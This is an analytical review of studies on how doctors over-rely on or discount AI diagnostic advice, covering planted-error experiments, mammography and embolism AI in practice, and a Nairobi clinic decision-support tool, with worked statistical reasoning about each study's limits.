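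The evidence that doctors underweight accurate AI advice is mixed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on 82 difficult hormone cases with PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. Five junior specialists answered first and then saw PULSE's advice. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their first errors. They probably adopted PULSE's correct advice at a higher rate than that, because PULSE was also wrong on some of the cases they first got wrong.

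Three other junior specialists saw PULSE's output from the start. Their diagnoses correlated less closely with PULSE's (0.29 to 0.60) than the final diagnoses of the five who answered first (0.72 to 0.88). This is the opposite of what we would expect if committing to an answer made doctors less willing to change it. But with only eight doctors, the difference may be due to who was in each group.

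*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, suggests the opposite, since doctors who answered first did worse on the decisions that matter most to patients. But GPT-4 had received their answers before giving its own, and it often repeated them. In a study of whether doctors change their answers after advice, the AI has to answer without seeing the doctor's answer. Otherwise it may repeat her mistake, and the study will miss a case where its advice could have helped her.

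A second look at a case might also improve a doctor's answer without any advice. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group to rule this out, but the second look seems to have done little. In the 44 decisions where the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, no doctor ended with the right answer.

These counts depend on the accuracy of the diagnostic standard. If the standard is wrong, a doctor who was right to follow the AI can be counted as misled, and one who was right to reject its advice can be counted as having missed useful help. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people labelled medical images with an AI's help. Measured overreliance was 15.6% against the original labels and 7.8% against an independent standard. Part of the drop may reflect easier images, since the second figure covers only the 27 of 50 that were unambiguous.

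Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although their AI was right 86% of the time on the full set. Some studies plant wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, only 10% of family doctors disagreed with a fictitious AI's wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion. A resistance rate from such a study can be informative, but the number of AI errors reflects the researchers' choice of cases, not how often doctors would meet wrong advice at work.

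## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

An accurate AI makes too few mistakes for a small experiment to show how doctors respond to them. Researchers therefore plant errors or pick cases the AI got wrong. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that doctors can rely on AI too much.

### Radiologists at every level of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

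| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

The drop in each row overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without advice, right suggestions raised her score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. A wrong category also doesn't always affect the patient. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both mean there is no sign of cancer.

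Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to establish that experts are immune to false alarms.

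### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how well clinicians performed alone. They asked 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

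Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%.

About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, colored overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. These could have exposed the bias, for example by highlighting low bone density in a patient over 80 when the question was about the lungs. But biased predictions still lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points. The drop was 2.3 points smaller than for clinicians without heatmaps, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that it highlights the bones and work out that the model is using them as a sign of age.

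Heatmaps seemed to help more in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a smaller experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted the AI's suggestion by one category on 30% of them. The radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it before forming their own view, and in 34% when they saw it afterwards. This suggests that forming a view first gave them little protection against wrong advice. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17–18%, but the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice by then, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

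Wrong advice also misled doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received its real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

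The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the loss on those vignettes was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger. But the trial had no group without access to AI, so the 14 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course made physicians more careful.

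Wrong suggestions can mislead doctors even when no AI is involved. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 44 physicians assessed a simulated patient, and 23 of them were first given a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Only 15 of those 23 reached the right diagnosis, and six diagnosed the embolism, while 20 of the other 21 physicians were right. When an AI misleads doctors, the reason may therefore have less to do with automation than with how they treat any diagnosis they have just heard.

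### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might correct the AI if they could see its advice failing. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, using an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered.

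The AI's labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
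| Drug's rated effect on "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rated effect on "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. The drug would have cured six or seven more of them.

In the second experiment, physicians rated a useless drug 47 even for patients the AI predicted would respond poorly. The AI's label can explain the 20-point gap between the two groups of patients, but not why physicians believed the drug worked at all. People often credit a treatment for recoveries when most patients would have recovered without it, which Vinas and colleagues call an illusion of causality.

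The label may also have had its effect because it was a label, rather than because it came from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among lay people in experiments that did not present the classification as an AI's.

Seeing 60 patients gave the physicians less evidence than it might seem. In the first experiment, a physician who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients saw only three go untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. She could still have compared recovery rates among the patients she treated, which were roughly 70% for both labels (about 19 of the 27 "highly sensitive" patients and about 12 of the 17 others).

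Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These are good reasons for the physicians' first few decisions, but weaker ones for the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

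### Fewer cancers found, but fewer false alarms

It isn't always clear whether doctors who move towards an AI's answers are making a mistake. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a study in which three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two of the three decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. The radiologists read the whole set without AI, then again with AI six weeks later.

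| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled or flagged (of 379) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) | 261 (69%) |
| Healthy women cleared (of 379) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) | 364 (96%) |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught before and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. But they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

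Whether this made things worse depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. In this set of mammograms, the radiologists avoided about three false alarms for each extra cancer they missed. Someone who considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as a false alarm would say the AI did harm.

In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the same person could reach the opposite conclusion. If 50 out of 10,000 women had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity changed by as much as they did in the study, the radiologists would miss about three more cancers and recall about 1,900 fewer healthy women. The real benefit would be much smaller, because the radiologists who originally screened these women had already cleared 98% of the healthy ones.

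Women the AI did not flag were also much more likely to have cancer in the study than they would be in ordinary screening. The AI did not flag 118 women with cancer and 364 without, so about one in four unflagged women in the study had cancer. With 50 cancers per 10,000 women, the figure would be about one in 600. A radiologist reassured by the absence of a flag would usually be right in ordinary screening, but that reaction was risky in the study, where the readers did not know how common cancer was.

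Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, radiologists shift towards the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which could be useful if a hospital chose that balance deliberately. In the second, they make more mistakes of every kind because they follow wrong suggestions. By the standard of an ideal reasoner, however, the first is a bias only if radiologists shift further than the evidence and the harm from each type of error justify.

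### Planted errors and real error rates

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but how often this happens in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If an AI behaved like the biased models in half of all cases, as in the experiment, clinicians would lose about 4 points on average. They would break even if it did so in about 20% of cases, and gain about 2 points if it did so in 5%.

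In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the AI's suggestions after the first ten were deliberately wrong. Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the suggestions, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane's team consider their error rate far higher than that of any system in clinical use.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies of real screening mammograms, found much lower error rates. At the highest cut-off it examined for Transpara, a commercial program, the pooled false-alarm rate was about 11% and the missed-cancer rate was 0.12%. Ordinary AI support can also help readers. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it.

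Planting many errors also makes it harder to judge whether the doctors were being unreasonable. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were right, so a radiologist who noticed this had good reason to trust the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at 11 in 12, or 92%, but only 70% of the later suggestions were right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the study's figures to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

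But a low overall error rate can be misleading, because most women who attend screening do not have cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, for example, describes an experiment in which ten readers used a commercial AI. The AI missed the cancer on 14 of the 60 mammograms in the test. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

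Those 14 misses make up 23% of the test, almost 200 times the rate in the review of real screening. Most of that difference arises because so many of the women in the test had cancer. The AI missed 14 of their 40 cancers, or 35%, close to the 31% that the program in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study missed. An AI may therefore miss a cancer in only about one screening examination in a thousand, yet give false reassurance about a large share of the women who have the disease.

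Some of the AI's other errors did no harm. On healthy mammograms where it raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The program marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so a mark with a low score could have reassured a reader who was already worried. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did after seeing the AI's marks, which scored 10 and 35.

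### Errors in unfamiliar cases

A more serious reply to the argument about planted errors is that real errors may cluster in unfamiliar cases, where doctors are least able to catch them. Suppose an AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 patients with unusual conditions. Its accuracy is 95% overall and about 99% on ordinary patients, but only 60% on the unusual ones. A doctor who has learned to trust it on ordinary patients will trust it far too much on unusual ones.

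Biased training data can cause an AI's errors to cluster in one group of patients. If doctors in the past often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses may learn that women are at low risk. It could then keep missing heart failure in women while its average accuracy looked good.

Some evidence suggests that doctors are worse at catching errors when a case is unfamiliar or unclear. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study were more likely to drop a correct suspicion of cancer when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, than when they saw conspicuous calcium deposits. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but not specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and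 asking the model for further analysis did not restore it.

However, a doctor who cannot catch an AI's error may well have made an error of her own without it. If she would correctly diagnose only 40 of the 100 unusual patients alone, she would still do better by following the AI, which diagnoses 60 correctly. If a specialist would get 75 right alone, following the AI would reduce that to 60. Clustered errors are therefore a reason for scepticism mainly for doctors who remain more accurate than the AI on unusual cases and can recognise those cases. Software that withholds uncertain predictions could help other doctors, but only if it can detect unusual cases.

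### How one group can make both errors

The study by Dratsch and colleagues is well-known evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, but its participants also rejected correct advice. The table applies the radiologists' average scores to the 40 mammograms that followed the first ten.

| | Errors despite a right suggestion (of 28) | Errors after a wrong suggestion (of 12) | Right in total (of 40) |
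|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 5.7 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 5.2 | 9.0 | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 5.0 | 6.5 | 28.5 |
| Accepting every suggestion | 0 | 12 | 28 |

All three groups of radiologists gave a wrong rating to about one in five of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was correct. As a result, the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, even though the researchers had made 30% of them wrong. The very experienced group would have done about the same.

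A doctor who always gives the AI's advice the same weight can follow it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved too little if the true figure is 60%, but if it is 40%, the advice has made her estimate worse.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 28 pathology experts made such estimates alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. On average, the experts gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's. The AI generally improved their performance, but they abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Because that rate counts errors judged in hindsight, it cannot show whether the experts gave the AI too much weight.

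Both errors also seem to have occurred in the screening study. With the AI's help, the radiologists recalled 53 healthy women. The AI had flagged only 15 healthy women in total, so the radiologists overruled correct advice on at least 38 of those they recalled. Yet they also missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI. If they had trusted it more, they would probably have recalled fewer healthy women but missed even more cancers.

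## What doctors do with AI findings in everyday practice

Hospital records can show how often doctors reject an AI's findings, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the doctors were right. Unlike researchers running an experiment, hospital staff don't know at the time which of the AI's answers are wrong, and often nobody finds out later.

### Blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at one large US health system, before and after it introduced an AI. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heatmap over the suspicious spot. When it finds none, it shows a grey marker.

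Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But most scans show no clot, and this alone could produce the gap. The table shows the results per 1,000 scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI flagged nothing | 16 | 878 |

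Radiologists overruled 17 of the AI's 106 flags (16%) and 16 of its 894 negative results (1.8%). The rates differ because the AI flagged far fewer cases than it cleared, so this difference is not good evidence that radiologists distrust the AI's positive findings in particular.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. Radiologists disagreed with 2–3% of the AI's negative results throughout.

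### Learning or growing deference?

Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. In that case, some of the early rejections were automation neglect, and experience corrected it. Or they may have stopped checking the flags carefully, which would be a shift towards automation bias. The researchers raise both possibilities, and add that fear of liability may also have pushed radiologists to agree with the AI.

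Suppose an AI flags 100 suspected clots a year, of which 88 are real and 12 are false alarms.

| | Real clots rejected (of 88) | False alarms rejected (of 12) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Second year, after learning | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Radiologists reject 12 flags in both versions of the second year, so comparing rejection rates does not distinguish them. Even the radiologists who defer to the AI make fewer errors than in the first year, because it is usually right. But they now accept eight false alarms instead of two, and those patients may get blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. Missing a real clot is usually worse, since more than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die.

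To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the false alarms radiologists rejected each year. A panel could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from both years, without seeing the AI's result or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would still reject most of the false alarms in the second year.

The fall may also have other causes. The vendor improved the software's interface during the period, and the group of radiologists changed. Tracking the same radiologists from year to year would show how much of the fall came from people changing their minds.

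The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the key image in an alert. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of the flags. Those who did so least often (8% of alerts) and most often (45%) both accepted about 81%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who did so least often bypassed the alerts, while those who did so most often examined them and found reasons to disagree. Rejecting a flag without looking at it seems more like neglect, but a radiologist can study the scan itself without moving the cursor over the alert.

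Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were similar, they cannot all have been right. Part of this spread is chance, because some radiologists saw very few flags. The AI flags about one scan in nine, and the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of only seven.

### The selective labels problem

Rejecting an AI's flag is an error only if the AI was right, and doctors seldom test the patients whose flags they reject. This is the selective labels problem, in which the doctor's decision determines which patients get the test that could show the decision was wrong.

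Of every 1,000 scans in the embolism study, 17 had an AI flag that the radiologist rejected. The records don't show how many of these flags were correct. If none were, the radiologists missed no clots that the AI had found. If all were, and the radiologists' own diagnoses were also correct, they missed 17 of 122 clots, or 14%.

The AI's published accuracy would narrow the range, but figures for similar products can mislead. A meta-analysis cited in the study found that such programs average 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If 10% of patients have a clot, a program with that accuracy flags 214 of every 1,000 scans, 126 of them wrongly, so radiologists should reject most of its flags. But the AI in this health system flagged only about half that many scans, so its flags were probably much more reliable.

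For a few patients, a second scan gives some evidence of whether the first reading was right. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 3.8% had another within 30 days. Judging by the reported percentages, about 26 of these were patients whose radiologist had rejected the AI's flag for a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was a clot in eight of them and that there was none in 17.

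The AI was not necessarily right about eight of the 26. Doctors are more likely to rescan patients who stay ill, so these 26 may be unlike the rest. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans. Even when the AI and the doctor had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the rescan only 36% of the time, presumably because treatment had worked for many of the other patients.

Death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, but this is also weak evidence about the rejected flags. Only 1.7% of scans had a rejected flag, so even a high error rate among them would barely change the overall death rate.

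Long follow-up can solve much of the problem if patients come back whatever the doctor decided. Breast screening comes close to this, because programmes invite the same women every two or three years and cancer registries record tumours that appear in between.

### An AI as the second reader

Two people read each mammogram in the UK's breast screening programme. If they disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where experienced readers look again and make the final decision. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

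In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so the results did not affect anyone's care. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, which let them count cancers the original screening had missed.

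With the AI as second reader, the process caught 49.2% of cancers and cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two human readers. Both detection rates are low because the total number of cancers includes those found up to three years later. The researchers estimate that the AI would save about 40% of the reading time, even though it sent more cases to arbitration.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it recommended recalling a healthy woman. They also overruled its recall recommendations for 93 women who had cancer, so they were right in 96% of the cases where they rejected an AI recall.

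That figure makes the arbitrators look better than they were because so few of the women had cancer. A better test is whether they overruled the AI less often when it was right. They clearly did for cancers that the original screening had found, wrongly overruling the AI on only 13 of 352. The other 80 women for whom they wrongly overruled it had cancers that appeared later, either between screenings or at the next one. The AI's reported sensitivity implies that it had flagged about 105 women with these later cancers. The arbitrators overruled roughly three-quarters of those flags, about the same proportion as for healthy women, so they showed no ability to tell these early warnings from false alarms.

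Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer early disappeared at arbitration. If a recall by either reader had been enough, the process with the AI would have caught about a third of the cancers diagnosed later, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were about 8% and 6%.

If the arbitrators had accepted every AI flag they rejected, they would have recalled another 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, or about 25 false alarms per cancer. The recalls they did approve included about four false alarms per cancer. A programme might reasonably decide that 25 is too many, so the 93 cancers do not by themselves show that the arbitrators gave the AI too little weight.

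The AI also had not always found the cancer. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in those places was right about them, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the breast. The most likely cases of neglect are the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

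The arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. About 75% of the 93 women had them on file, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. A spot that hasn't changed for three years is usually less worrying, but it may have falsely reassured the arbitrators about some of these women.

Arbitrators may have discounted the AI more than they did people. They discarded about 75% of the correct early recalls when the AI was second reader, and about 59% when both readers were human. But the AI's flags differed from the human readers' flags, and many were in the wrong place. A fairer test would show arbitrators identical marks and vary only whether they came from a person or an AI.

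### Women whose flags were dismissed

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested an AI alongside two radiologists in live screening. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag.

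Every 1,000 flags by the AI led to 46 recalls and about ten cancers found, while every 1,000 flags by a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five cancers found. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the AI's lead was smaller but still large when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, which were found in 13% of the AI's recalls and 3.07% of the radiologist's.

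These figures suggest, but do not prove, that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. A similar pattern could appear if a few of the AI's flags pointed to obvious cancers and the rest were obviously harmless. Radiologists would then recall very few women, find cancer in many of them, and miss nothing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many of the women who were flagged but not recalled had cancer. The trial's researchers planned to check this once enough time had passed for missed cancers to appear.

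Norway's screening programme has already done this check for flags raised by people. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women, including 30,242 whom at least one radiologist had flagged but whose flags were dismissed in joint discussion. Within two years, 117 of the women with dismissed flags (3.9 per 1,000) were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom neither radiologist had flagged. The next screening found cancer in another 277 of the women with dismissed flags.

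A dismissed flag was therefore still a warning, but a weak one, since more than 98% of the women whose flags were dismissed had no cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening. A programme that uses AI could make the same comparison for dismissed AI flags. If cancer were much more common after a dismissed AI flag than after a dismissed human one, radiologists would have good reason to take the AI's flags more seriously.

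Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, ran an AI on old mammograms from 119 women in Switzerland whose cancers appeared between screenings. The AI gave 25% of the women a score of at least 50 out of 100, and radiologists had never discussed a little under half of those high-scoring cases. But 13% of women without cancer also score that high, so the likelihood ratio of such a score is only about 1.9, far too weak to justify recalling everyone who gets one. The study isn't evidence of neglect, because the radiologists did not have the AI at the time.

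An AI may give a woman with cancer a high score because of something other than the cancer, as it did for many of the women in London. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place in 35% of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in another 24%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 more, in women who had had breast surgery or still had clips in place from a biopsy. The AI gave ten of them an intermediate or high score but marked the actual cancer in only three. Researchers who count every high score as a correct warning will overestimate how much correct advice doctors rejected.

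### Safety warnings in Nairobi clinics

Njeri, a health worker in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. An AI tool that checks her work helped her act on it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

Njeri's employer, Penda Health, runs a network of primary care clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

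*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half of the clinicians. For the other clinicians, the software generated the same warnings but did not display them, so the researchers could see how often problems were resolved without a warning.

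At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians saw the warnings. Penda reviewed the red warnings and judged them generally good. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

In between, Penda found that the software was often so slow that the clinician might already have explained the treatment to the patient or sent them to the pharmacy before a warning appeared. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool. Penda also told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved and how they compared with their peers, which surprised many of them.

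Penda made these changes at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most. But the early failure was at least partly due to timing. A clinician who receives good advice after the patient has left the room is not showing automation neglect.

An unresolved warning did not always mean there was an error, either. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of visits and judged whether they contained a significant mistake. The table shows how often they found one, by the color of the AI's last response on that part of the visit.

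| Last response | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Red warnings about diagnosis and treatment were informative, but the physicians found no significant diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. Warnings about tests did not help identify errors, so a clinician who ignored them lost little. The physicians' judgments are also an unreliable standard, since two of them reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error.

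After Penda's campaign to encourage use of the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions had been 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. The improvement is consistent with the idea that clinicians had been losing some of the tool's benefit by not heeding its warnings, although the ranges of uncertainty for the two periods overlap.

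One reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Penda was also grading clinicians on unresolved warnings, and they could clear some of these by writing fuller notes without changing the patient's care. The physicians who looked for errors saw only the notes, so they could have mistaken fuller notes for better care.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later randomised trial of the tool, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, although notes and treatment plans were better with it. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it does show that getting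 clinicians to act on more warnings does not necessarily lead to a visible improvement in patients' health, at least within two weeks.

### Certified software that saved time

Hospitals may adopt AI because it is fast, even if it doesn't make their doctors more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes an example, in which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, the language model certified for medical use in Europe, with 82 physicians from seven hospitals in Germany and Norway. The product is already on sale, but the trial used vignettes rather than live patients.

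Each physician tried to diagnose three uncommon diseases, first unaided and then with either the Prof. Valmed software or their usual resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. Physicians using the software took 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206.

This result has a different explanation from the similar one in the diagnosis trial, where doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 even though it scored far above them on its own. Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the doctors using it, MedPage Today reports. On average, those doctors would have gained nothing by following its first choice every time.

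The researchers found substantial overreliance on the software and little underreliance, which is partly to be expected because its first choice was wrong in two-thirds of cases. Using it also raised participants' average confidence in their diagnoses to 57%, although only 33% of the diagnoses were correct.

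## Why experts discount accurate advice, and when they are right to

The doctors who used Prof. Valmed were much too confident in their diagnoses. People who overrate their own judgement this much will tend to give an AI's advice too little weight, even if they have nothing against the AI. Others may distrust machines, or worry about who will be blamed if the advice is wrong. Doctors also sometimes discount the advice for good reason.

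### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 5%, but findings she rates at 5% are present 15% of the time. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6, and she gives it full weight, which brings her to 24%. The right answer is 51%, because she should have started from 15%. A colleague who correctly starts from 15% but treats the AI's ratio as 1.8 also ends at 24%. Their final answers alone therefore can't show which radiologist overrated her own judgment and which underrated the AI.

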